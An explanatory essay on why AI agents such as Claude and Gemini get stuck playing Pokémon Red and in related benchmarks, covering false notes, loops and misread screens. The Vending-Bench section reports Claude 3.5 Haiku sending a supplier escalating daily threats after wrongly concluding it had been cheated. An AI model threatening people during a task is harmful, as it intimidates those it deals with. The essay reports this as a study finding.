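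Bradshaw instead attributes the failure to Claude never working out that it had to talk to Bill. The two explanations are compatible, because Bill lives north of Cerulean and the way south opens only after the player has visited him. Claude was right that it needed to go south eventually, but it kept following its notes back to look for an exit it couldn't use yet, and the notes stayed the same after every failed search.

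Hershey gave Claude a more elaborate memory for the next run, with separate short-term and long-term files that it could edit, store and archive. A friend whom Bradshaw quotes thought this improved Claude's navigation. But better memory also preserves false statements and makes them easier to find, and Claude soon stored an important one.

### The blackout strategy

Justis Mills wrote *The Blackout Strategy* (2025) while the second public run was still going on. Mills reports that Claude was fairly deep in Mt. Moon when its whole team fainted, which sent it back to the last Pokémon Center it had visited. That Center is outside the cave's entrance, but Claude decided it was on the far side. Claude then added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and, as Engadget also reports, deleted its notes on the cave.

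The map made the mistake easier to believe, because Mt. Moon cuts Route 4 in two and both halves have the same name. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. The harness correctly gave Claude's location as Route 4, so Claude concluded that it could walk to Cerulean from there. It wrote down a route that went back along Route 3, then onto a northern part of Route 4 and into the city. No such route exists, but Claude described it as one it had "already verified".

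Claude therefore searched for the path outside the cave, bumped into walls for a while and eventually wandered back into Mt. Moon. According to its notes, it had now gone backwards. It decided that if it couldn't find the way out quickly, it would let all its Pokémon faint so that it would wake up at the Pokémon Center again. It wrote this plan into a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and relied on that file, neglecting all its others. By the time Mills wrote about it, Claude had lost on purpose at least eight times in a row.

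Some of these blackouts undid progress. The viewer who described the Cerulean wall saw Claude get well on its way to the true exit by accident, then faint on purpose because it thought it was going the wrong way. Each blackout also halves the player's money, so eight blackouts leave 1/256 of the original sum unless the player earns more in between.

Mills says some people saw the repeated sacrifices as a sign of misalignment, meaning the model was pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. He disagrees, and the notes support him. Claude was still trying to reach Cerulean City, and if it really had been past Mt. Moon, fainting would have been a slow but sensible way to get back to the right side.

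*On Getting Unstuck* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which Claude thought a blackout might send it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. The reasoning Mills quotes from the stream contradicts this. Claude expected to return to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, so it understood the rule about blackouts but was wrong about where that Pokémon Center was. Mills's account is the better evidence because he was writing during the run, while the examples in the later essay came from a list written by Claude Opus 4.7.

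#### Why eight failures didn't change its mind

The strategy seemed to work every time, because Claude woke up at the Pokémon Center as it had wanted, and it celebrated. The only sign of a problem was that it then failed to find the path to Cerulean. A failed search is weak evidence that a path doesn't exist, especially for a player who often misses things on the screen.

Weak evidence can still add up if the player keeps count of failed searches. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Claude is 95% sure a path exists, and that each search would have a 30% chance of finding it if it did. The odds that the path exists start at 19 to 1, and each failed search multiplies them by 0.7. After one failure, Claude should be 93% sure. After eight, the odds are 19 × 0.7⁸, or about 1.1 to 1, and Claude should be only 52% sure.

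If Claude's notes keep the word "verified" but leave out the failed searches, its confidence never falls to 52%. It starts each search at 95%, drops to 93% when the search fails, and returns to 95% when Claude rereads its notes. Each step looks fairly reasonable, and the belief can last for the whole run.

#### How it got out

Mills says that Claude's critic at first strongly reinforced the false belief that Claude had beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to go straight to Cerulean. The viewer on Bradshaw's post put the chances of Claude ever questioning this belief at "basically zero".

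But the critic later detected that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude changed its plan to go through Mt. Moon after all. The critic could detect the loop without having the Pokémon Center's location, because a list of repeated blackouts shows that a plan isn't working, even to a reader who accepts all the assumptions behind it. The viewer who reported the escape thought that the critic's prompt included a specific instruction to stop loops.

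### Which run it was, and how long it took

Accounts differ on whether Claude spent 69, 78 or "nearly 80" hours in Mt. Moon, and on whether its deliberate blackouts happened in the second or third run. The earliest posts resolve most of these differences. Bradshaw counts an initial test as the first run, so his second and third runs are the first and second public ones. Engadget places the blackouts in the third run, which fits Bradshaw's numbering, while Mills counts only the streamed runs and places them in the second.

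| | First public run | Second public run |
|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw's number | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| Time to get through Mt. Moon | 78 hours | 68 to 69 hours |
| Main false belief | There is a way through Cerulean's southern wall | Route 4 reaches Cerulean without crossing Mt. Moon |
| Deliberate blackouts | None reported | At least eight |
| What happened | Ended after 35,000 actions | Reached Cerulean after the critic noticed the loop |

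Mills's own figures are consistent with this. He says the cave took Claude a little over three days the first time (78 hours is 3.25 days) and a little under three days the second (69 hours is just under 2.9 days).

Later retellings mix up the two runs. Landymore's *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* gives the "nearly 80" hours without saying which run they are from. *Research Notes* says Claude spent 69 hours in Mt. Moon "the first time", partly because it was looking for a way around the cave. Both the 69 hours and the search are from the second public run. "The first time" probably distinguishes that run from a later one in which Claude was again stuck in the cave.

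These figures also give a rough idea of how long the false belief lasted. Bradshaw reports that Claude blacked out after losing a battle at the 25-hour mark. If that was the blackout it misunderstood, the belief lasted up to 44 hours, or around 11,000 actions at Claude's rate of about 250 an hour at the time.

The new memory system may partly explain why the second run was about ten hours faster. Mills thinks it helped Claude explore a little more efficiently and made the blackout strategy possible. But with only one run under each system, the difference could easily be luck.

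### Early assumptions in a controlled test

A livestream can't show how common this problem is, because viewers remember the strangest episodes. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem under more controlled conditions. They gave five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, three small artificial worlds with hidden rules. The models had to work out the rules by experimenting and then submit a description of them. They could take notes and run Python code.

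In the first world, the model moves around a 10 × 10 grid of letters, and each letter changes the model's score or energy in a fixed way. In the second, it enters two sequences of five letters and sees what five hidden rules do to them. In the third, a genetics laboratory, it breeds alien organisms that have three copies of each gene and tries to find out how they inherit traits.

A model can easily form a wrong theory early in these worlds. In the grid, for example, the letter A gives the player 2 points if the total number of steps is divisible by three, and otherwise takes away 1 point. A model that lands on A at steps 2, 5 and 7 loses a point each time. It might well write "A takes away 1 point" and move on to the other letters.

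In the main experiment, the models had to take 50 steps in each of the first two worlds and 25 in the laboratory before submitting. In a second version, they could stop whenever they liked. The difference was clearest in the letter-sequence world, where the five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when the number of steps was fixed and 18 to 25 when they could choose it. They scored poorly under both conditions. So the models were often ready to submit a wrong answer early, but making them continue didn't reliably lead them to a better one. People who tried the tasks scored higher than the models.

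Luo and colleagues read through the models' runs and identified two main causes of failure. One is "in-context locking", in which a model settles on an early assumption or habit and then explores only a narrow range of similar actions. The other is a lack of ability, for instance in logic or planning.

They also checked the models' token probabilities for signs of locking in. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. For GLM-4.5, one of the five models, the median entropy fell over a run and rose slightly at the end, when the model wrote its answer.

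The entropy of GLM-4.5's text fell, meaning the text became more predictable. Luo and colleagues say this confirms the locking effect, but that claim is too strong. Entropy would also fall if the model had correctly learned how the world works, or if it was repeatedly filling in the same kind of tool call. Showing that a mistake made the text predictable requires reading individual runs.

#### Does the length of the task matter?

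Luo and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the tasks were long. They varied the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. The score is a percentage of the maximum, and each correct rule is worth the same, so multiplying the score by the number of hidden rules gives the average number GLM-4.5 found.

| Hidden rules | Score | Rules found on average | Tool calls | Tool calls per hidden rule |
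|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 | 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 9.37% | 0.28 | 84 | 28 |
| 4 | 7.03% | 0.28 | 87 | 22 |
| 5 | 5.62% | 0.28 | 88 | 18 |

Luo and colleagues take the falling score as a sign that task length is the main problem and that single rules aren't especially hard to infer. The table only partly supports this. GLM-4.5 failed about two times out of three even with a single rule, so the rules were hard for it. As the number of rules rose from two to five, it found the same number on average, and the percentage fell because there were more to find. It also made fewer tool calls per rule, and less testing could lower the score without any locking.

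More steps didn't reliably help. When Luo and colleagues varied the limit between 25 and 150 steps, GLM-4.5's score in the grid rose to 7.30 at 125 steps, then fell to 6.56 at 150. In the genetics laboratory it did best with only 25 steps. Each result comes from 32 runs, so luck affects these results less than anything from the streams, though the small drop in the grid could still be chance.

#### Notes can also help

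The ordinary runs averaged fewer than 80,000 tokens, and the models could read up to 128,000, so in most cases a model's early observations were probably still in its context when it went wrong. A false assumption can therefore survive even when no summary has removed the evidence against it. The loss of evidence in Gemini's summaries and Claude's notes makes false beliefs harder to correct, but the models' reliance on what they have already written is a problem even without that loss.

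Luo and colleagues also tried clearing the history when it neared the context limit and telling the model to reread its notes. This method, which is similar to how Claude's harness works, improved GLM-4.5's results in the longer runs. Notes may occasionally preserve a false belief and still be better than a very long record full of old attempts.

### The comparison with amnesia

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025) compares Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of their life. Because Claude depended so much on its notes, one wrong assumption in them could ruin its progress for days. A good note let it repeat a difficult task almost as well as a person could.

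Later runs had examples of both useful and false notes. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone without one of the two items it needed, and much later used its notes to go straight back for it. But the same model spent 112,000 steps in a mansion on Cinnabar Island, where it kept writing down mistakes about which switches opened which barriers. Its successor, Opus 4.6, wrote a useful note on what the floor switches in Victory Road looked like, then deleted it while tidying its files.

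According to *Research Notes*, models have no real sense of how long a task took, which helps explain why they sometimes fail to write down the most useful things. After three days on a puzzle, a person knows that the solution is worth recording, but a model that can see only the last part of the attempt may treat the puzzle as easy.

A model may believe a note that contradicts what is in front of it, and amnesia doesn't explain this. *Research Notes* describes how OpenAI's o3 got the position of some items in Professor Oak's laboratory wrong by two tiles, then walked around a small part of the room for hundreds of actions, although the items visibly weren't there. A person with amnesia who read the same note would look at the empty floor and cross it out. o3 kept track of its context better than the other models, which seems to have made the error last longer. Claude 3.7 was more likely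 to notice that its earlier statements were nonsense.

People with amnesia can also learn skills through practice. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. Claude's training ends before the game begins, and playing doesn't change the model. Even after a hundred trips through the same cave, it has no habit that could lead it the right way when its notes are wrong.

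## Repeating the same failed action for hours or days

A false note can lead a model to repeat a failed action, as with Claude's deliberate blackouts in Mt. Moon. But the models also repeated failed actions when their notes were right. An early viewer of the Claude stream saw it write that it had thoroughly checked a wall for passages, then check the same wall again whenever it came into view. Such loops had at least three causes: a long history of old attempts, puzzles whose goal looks closer than it is, and a short list of ideas that the model tried in rotation.

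### Copying from a long history

Google noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this anecdotal and doesn't say how often Gemini repeated itself at different context lengths. Hard puzzles may also have led to longer contexts and more repetition, because they gave Gemini more to reason about.

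Google suggests that reasoning over a long text in many steps is harder than finding a fact in it. But its benchmarks show that finding facts also gets harder as the text gets longer. On a retrieval test called LOFT, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.0% with texts of up to about 128,000 tokens and 69.8% with a million. On a more difficult test, MRCR-V2, its score fell from 58.0% to 16.4%. So Gemini might sometimes repeat an action because it overlooks the record of that action failing.

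The record might also encourage the repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small language models on decisions such as which software tool to call next. For each decision, Gumaan measured how likely the models were to choose each of four possible actions, one of which was a mistake. The mistake's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after a failed attempt and its error message were added to the context.

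Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. About 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text from their input. Telling them not to repeat the call didn't fix this. The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. A larger model may make better use of an error message.

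*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar "frequency bias": models tend to choose the action that appears most often in their context, even when they have seen another action earn a higher reward. Training them with rewards reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The viewer who noticed the wall saw Claude do much the same thing in Mt. Moon, where it reached a ladder it had rarely visited, then ran back to try one it had seen hundreds of times. Claude seemed drawn to the places its notes mentioned most.

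Copying does not seem to be the whole problem, because *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found more loops when an agent had a shorter history. It counts an agent as looping if it repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of its runs when it could read its full history. This rose to 57.3% when it had to summarise its history every time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048.

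They also took 300 of these histories and deleted only the latest tool call and its result. Qwen then made the same call again 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was still there.

So a record of an action made repetition more likely in Gumaan's test and much less likely in Chen and colleagues' test. The choice of actions probably explains much of the difference. Gumaan picked the mistakes in advance, and the models were unlikely to choose them until they appeared in the context. Chen and colleagues used calls that Qwen had already chosen, so it was likely to choose them again without the record. When Gumaan let the models act freely, deleting a failed attempt and retrying from the same context also led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. Gumaan concludes that the context needs to change after a failure, but not by adding the text of the failed action.

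A model can therefore loop because it has too much history or too little, and some length in between may work best. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the history in a task where an agent must install software packages without knowing which versions work together. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Turns of history kept | Gemini 3 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
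|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65.8% | 18.3% |
| 150 | 70.0% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| 50 | 70.8% | 11.7% |

Both models did best with 100 turns, which is also how often Zhang's harness summarised Gemini's actions. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Xu and colleagues say these tasks end after 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the first two rows describe the same condition and the four-point gap between Gemini's scores is due to chance.

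### Goals that look close

Google uses the term "topological trap" for a puzzle where the goal seems near and easy to reach but the correct route starts by leading away from it. It gives three examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro found difficult:

- On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the right staircase are both to the south, but the player has to go the long way around to reach them.
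- Route 13 is an outdoor maze with only one way through, a narrow pass at the top.
- On the third floor of Victory Road, the player must push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left, ignoring the other boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

Claude had the same trouble. Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps on one spot in the Rocket Hideout, where it had to go left to reach a goal on its right. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well* describes an earlier case in Cerulean City, where the way south leads through a house and down a path on the right. Claude spent dozens of hours trying to leave. It finally got through the house, then jumped off a ledge and trapped itself in the city again.

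A model that decides on one move at a time can easily fail to complete a detour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a route starts with 12 moves away from the goal and that the model has a 20% chance of turning back before each one. It will complete all 12 moves only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). A model that works out the whole route first and then follows it has to choose the detour only once.

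This may be why the pathfinder solved the spinner floor in the Rocket Hideout in one try. The pathfinder was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model could solve the maze. Google says the model could often solve such puzzles when asked for the whole solution at once, as long as the context wasn't too long. The pathfinder's instructions to simulate a search and check the result may have helped as much as planning the whole route did.

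### Four days at Erika's Gym

Erika is the fourth Gym Leader, and the player has to cut down a small tree to get to her gym. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or roughly 8,000 steps, trying to get in. It walked in circles around the top of the building and tried to get through solid walls. It associated the move CUT with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. It walked past the tree, one of many objects it overlooked while searching for something else.

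*On Getting Unstuck* compares this kind of failure to a problem the author had as a child, "being bad at generating options". Claude had a correct clue and plenty of patience, but it kept returning to the same few ideas. Switching between ideas can also hide the loop. If a model walks around a building, tries a wall, tries the roof and walks around again, no single action fails many times in a row.

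Claude eventually gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, which the game lets players do first. More than 13,000 steps later, it came back and found the right tree almost immediately. It then took a few more hours to notice that it also had to cut down trees inside the gym to reach Erika.

The player learns nothing in the Rocket Hideout about how to enter the gym. Claude may have approached from a better direction this time, or been lucky. Its context also no longer contained thousands of recent steps of circling the building. If this helped, it would fit Gumaan's conclusion about changing the context after a failure, but one successful return isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

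#### How persistence can work without learning

A model that learns nothing from its failures can still get out of a loop by chance. Suppose it has a probability *p* of making the right move on each visit to the place where it is stuck, and that the visits are independent. Its chance of escaping within *n* visits is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05, that is about 51% after 14 visits and 90% after 45. If the model never considers the right move, *p* is zero and it never escapes.

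*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* says that "persistence does wonders". Viewers often decided that a run was doomed and asked the developer to step in, but then Claude stumbled into the solution. The post argues that a person as bad at the game as Claude would have given up long before.

Opus 4.5's visit to Silph Co., an office building with many floors, was probably the best example. The model needed a key card lying on the ground, but it had come to treat items on the ground as worthless. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, it spent just over 50,000 steps there, after taking only 29,000 to get that far. Then, on one of its many trips, it picked up the card for no obvious reason. Its chance of doing so on any one visit must have been very small. If the chance were 0.001 per visit, a model would need about 2,300 visits to have a 90% chance of success.

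Remembering failures makes persistence much more efficient. A *p* of 0.05 is the same as picking at random from 20 options when only one is right. A player who crosses off each failed option needs 10.5 tries on average and at most 20, while one who forgets them needs 20 on average and has a 10% chance of still being stuck after 45. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle in Victory Road by pushing the boulder onto every reachable tile. The later puzzles had too many possible positions for this to work well, and Opus stayed in Victory Road for months.

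Persistence is also less effective when giving up undoes progress. In Mt. Moon, Claude repeatedly used the move DIG to return to the entrance. If a cave had five difficult places and Claude had an 80% chance of getting past each one before giving up and digging out, it would have only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through on any one trip.

#### A new idea on the Cycling Road

Gemini once got stuck in a loop on the Cycling Road, where a slope constantly pushes the player south. It rolled onto a tile that was blocked on every side except the north, and Zhang's harness couldn't press buttons quickly enough to climb out. For four hours Gemini tried walking, the Escape Rope, DIG and other approaches that didn't work there, before it thought of something new and got out.

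Gemini finally escaped by using FLY, which players don't normally use that way. Google points out that this situation can't happen in the ordinary game, so Gemini couldn't have learned the solution from a walkthrough. Gemini was lucky to have already taught FLY to one of its Pokémon. Otherwise, the run would have been softlocked.

### How closely loops are linked to failure

Xu and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether agents can discover hidden rules by experimenting. It has 120 tasks, 30 in each of four environments, and each model tried every task four times. In one environment, the agent has up to 200 steps to switch on a set of lights. Each light responds only if certain other lights are on or off, and a failed attempt gives only a general failure message.

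Trying the same switch again can make sense after another light has changed, but it's pointless if nothing has changed. Xu and colleagues therefore define an agent's "loop ratio" as the share of its actions that immediately repeat an action in the same state without making progress. In the tasks with lights and software packages, models with higher loop ratios had lower success rates, and models with very high ratios couldn't solve the tasks.

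Gemini 3 Pro switched on all the lights in 44.2% of its runs. When the researchers told it the rules, it succeeded every time, so its difficulty was in discovering them. Xu and colleagues also read 47 of its failed runs, some of which had more than one problem:

| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Settled too early on a poor strategy | 38 |
| Didn't use information it had already found | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite the feedback | 13 |
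| Couldn't make a plan | 2 |

Exploring too little was about three times as common as plain repetition. The loop ratio would also miss much of what Claude did at Erika's Gym, because walking in a circle doesn't immediately repeat an action in the same place. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any earlier call that gave the same result.

Weak models may loop more and also fail for other reasons, so a link between looping and failure across models doesn't show that loops cause failure. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing runs by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs where it looped and 12% of those where it didn't. Qwen3-8B failed in 85% and 68%, respectively. Hard tasks could still have caused both the loops and the failures.

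*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a similar link when a language model tried to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. The more often trials contained loops, the lower the success rate, with a correlation of −0.69 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The model looped less when its observations were noisy, possibly because noise makes the same situation look slightly different each time, so the model is less likely to repeat the same response.

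### Agents that don't recover

Claude eventually got out of its loop at Erika's Gym, but *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that agents running a simulated vending machine rarely recovered from loops. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. It could read the last 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

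Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. An email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the products would be there that morning. They often arrived later in the day, so its first attempt to stock the machine failed. Waiting or checking again would have solved the problem, but many agents tried to fix something else.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the products arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Each wrong message may have made the next one more likely, as in Gumaan's experiment, by adding another example of the mistake to the context.

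Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover in one run. It declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. Then it reread an old email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It realised that the products had arrived after all, and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day memory filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. This is evidence against full memory as the cause, but nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory in tests with limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. A long history may therefore cause trouble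 well before the 100,000 tokens that Google mentions.

The researchers also removed the daily fee in some runs with GPT-4o mini. This should have made the business easier to run, but sales didn't increase, and the agent seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. Pokémon Red has no daily fee or time limit either, so Claude could walk around Erika's Gym for days without losing anything in the game.

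### Do children get stuck in the same way?

Early critics of Claude's play said it was worse than a six-year-old's. One reader replied that at the age of eight or nine they couldn't get out of the first room in Pokémon Red, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave the room, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. Other players had the same problem, and the remake, FireRed, made the carpet easier to notice.

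*On Getting Unstuck* describes its author's years of being stuck in Final Fantasy X, including repeated failures at one puzzle even with a printed walkthrough. Adults who don't play video games can also get stuck in the opening levels because they don't know the conventions that designers rely on. Designers test their games on people and change the parts that confuse them, but nobody tested Pokémon Red on language models.

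Critics also compared Claude with an average player who finishes Red in 26 hours. That average comes from a website where people enter their own times, so it mostly represents keen players who finished the game. If four out of ten children finished in 26 hours and the other six got stuck and quit, the website's average would be 26 hours however long those six had played.

Another reader, however, had played similar games as a child without understanding the English text, learning what everything did by pressing buttons. They were confident that they had needed far fewer actions than Claude, because after failing about five times in the same way they started to suspect that something was wrong. A commenter on *On Getting Unstuck* also thought Claude must lack some basic ability that most small children have.

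Unlike these children, Claude had read about the game during training and knew much of the plot. But a stuck child can ask a parent or look up the answer, and Claude had to continue alone. A fair comparison would need people who hadn't played the game before, had no outside help and were counted even if they gave up.

The benchmarks come closer to this, though they tested adults. People switched on all the lights in 81.7% of their attempts, almost twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate. In the power grid environment, another of the four, Gemini did slightly better than people, with 30% against 25%. Backlund and Petersson tested only one person, who finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, which is plausible but only their opinion. These results suggest that people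 are better at discovering some kinds of hidden rules, but we can't infer from them how a six-year-old would do in Mt. Moon.

### Would boredom help?

One viewer noticed that Claude would stand still and think for a long time, move one square up, think again and move one square down. A person would soon get bored, run as far as possible in every direction and try everything on the way. The viewer wondered whether models need something like boredom to avoid loops.

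Boredom could help because it makes an action less appealing each time it fails, even if the player doesn't know why. At Erika's Gym, boredom might have pushed Claude to try something outside its short list of ideas, which would have raised *p* in the formula above. Frustration can also lead a child to ask for help.

Boredom requires some memory of having done the same thing before, and Claude may remember too little of its play to get bored. That memory also has to affect what the model chooses. Gemini's map recorded how often it had visited each tile, and its prompt included an instruction to explore, but Gemini still got stuck in loops.

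Chen and colleagues tried two methods that resemble artificial boredom. The first was a program that refused any repeated tool call and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still attempted repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the program. For the second, they found places in the model's own runs where it had looped and later done something else, then trained it to prefer the later action.

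| After summarising at 4,096 tokens | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: runs with loops | 57.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B: average steps per task | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B: tasks solved | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B: runs with loops | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-32B: tasks solved | 37.7% | 44.8% |

The smaller model stopped wasting steps but solved hardly any more tasks, probably because it had been looping mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. The larger model solved noticeably more, perhaps because it could produce better actions once it stopped repeating the bad ones. Boredom would be most useful to a model that can solve the problem but keeps trying the wrong thing.

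Claude Opus 4.7 changed its approach sooner than earlier models, but commenters on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* thought this sometimes slowed it down. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get FLASH. This didn't help, because the harness already showed it where it could walk in the dark, and it still had to come back to the same maze. It also travelled back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time. Leaving Erika's Gym made sense, because Claude could make progress elsewhere in the meantime.

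## Mistaking what is on the screen

A model that can't tell one kind of tree from another may keep walking past the one it needs for days, however well it reasons. Some of the false beliefs and loops on the streams could therefore have come from misreading the screen. In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the professor Julian Togelius says the first difficulty for a language model playing a game is working out what the pixels mean.

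### How the game reaches the model

A model can receive the state of the game as an image, as text that the harness reads from the game's memory, or both. The model cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as it does with words. Text is more exact because the harness can write that a wall is directly to the player's left, while a model with only the picture has to infer this from a screen of 160 by 144 pixels.

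Descriptions of harnesses can be misleading about what the model sees. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* compares nine open-source harnesses, only one of which used screenshots alone. Some of the others were described as showing the model only the screen but also pasted the player's coordinates into the prompt, and in one of these the screenshot never reached the model.

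A model can also seem unable to see something because of where, or in what order, the harness presents it. In the tests in *Research Notes*, Gemini 2.5 consistently noticed the image only when all the text came before it in one block. o3 often overlooked information in tool call results, so the tester moved the text and the screenshot to a separate message.

### Gemini without the pictures

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored very well on tests with real-world images, but Google says it only occasionally used visual cues from the Game Boy screen. When Zhang removed all images from the context during one part of the game, Gemini played roughly as well as before.

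Google takes this as a sign that most of Gemini's performance didn't depend much on the pictures. That is true in this harness, where the text already gave the type of every explored tile and a picture added little, but it doesn't show how Gemini would have played with pictures alone. Google gives no figures and doesn't say which part of the game it was.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers several video games, found that images helped slightly or made no difference. On Pokémon Red, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 did at least as well with text and images as with text alone, and GPT-4o's score rose from 38.9 to 41.7. GPT-4o's gain may be a single step on the scale, because all the Pokémon scores the paper reports are multiples of 1/36. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, scored 75.0, between Claude 3.7 at 63.9 and Gemini at 83.3.

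Gemini's worst false beliefs arose while it was receiving accurate text about its position, its bag and the map. Seeing the screen more clearly wouldn't have helped it learn that the TEA doesn't exist in Blue. The vending-machine agents that misread a delivery date failed in a similar way without any screen. In *Orak*, OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't process images, kept walking down because it assumed, probably wrongly, that the exit was in that direction. Poor vision can cause false beliefs and loops and make them harder to correct, but models can develop both without it.

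### Claude's eyesight from 3.7 to Opus 4.7

Claude's harness gave it coordinates but not the map of every explored tile that Gemini had, so Claude relied more on recognising doors, trees and people in the screenshots. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey as saying that Claude 3.7 was "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". The model did much better with the written parts of the game, including battles.

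In the tests described in *Research Notes*, the tester gave Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and o3 an overlay that coloured walls and other obstacles red, open ground cyan and characters maroon. The models still mistook items for people and saw buildings on empty ground. In the starting bedroom, they usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more before finding the real stairs, mostly by accident. Claude's text map of its surroundings in Viridian Forest showed almost nothing but trees. o3 once spent 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, on something it wrongly took for a Pokémon Center.

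Some of these errors don't seem to come from poor vision. The models also tried to walk through squares that the overlay had marked in bright red. A red square is hard to miss, so they probably either didn't understand what the colour meant or gave their plan more weight than the marking.

Opus 4.5, which took over the Claude stream in late 2025, recognised what was on the screen much better than earlier Claude models. It found doors easily and identified gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared. It no longer confused Professor Oak with other characters, and it could pick Erika out of a group. A reader objected that nobody new to Pokémon could recognise Erika from her tiny picture, so the improvement might just have come from more images of the game in training. That may be part of the explanation, but earlier Claude models had also learned who these characters were and still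 couldn't pick them out.

Opus 4.7 improved again, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares its vision with Gemini's a year earlier. It could see the floor switches in Victory Road and, after zooming in, tell which way the arrows in the Rocket Hideout pointed, but it still mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt. In Cerulean City, it passed a building labelled "Poké" and decided that this was the shop because the roof was blue. Shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones in later Pokémon games, and Claude gave that knowledge more weight than the label. It could evidently read the label, because when it later found the building labelled "Mart", it worked out that the "Poke" building was probably the Pokémon Center.

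### The elevator in the Rocket Hideout

Opus 4.5 seemed to read the screen less accurately when it was close to a goal. At one spot in the Rocket Hideout, it had to go left to reach an elevator on its right, and the route began with two sliding tiles marked with arrows. It visited this spot dozens of times but, according to a viewer who followed the run, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five visits. It also kept trying to step onto nearby green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, although it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere.

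After hours of searching for the elevator, Claude also mistook some tables for it, and at the spot beside the arrows it mistook a grey wall for it. The real elevator, which Claude had seen earlier, looks more like an odd rug than a lift. *VideoGameBench* (2025) describes a similar error in the shooting game *Doom II*. Gemini 2.0 Flash had killed every enemy in the first room but kept writing that one was still alive, and it kept firing until it ran out of ammunition.

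The viewer's impression that such errors cluster near the goal is hard to check, because Claude spent so long by the arrows that people would have seen many errors there even if it made them equally often everywhere. The green boxes are better evidence, because Claude confused the same two objects more often in one place than in others. Claude may also have disregarded the arrows because the harness by then labelled arrow tiles the same way as obstacles.

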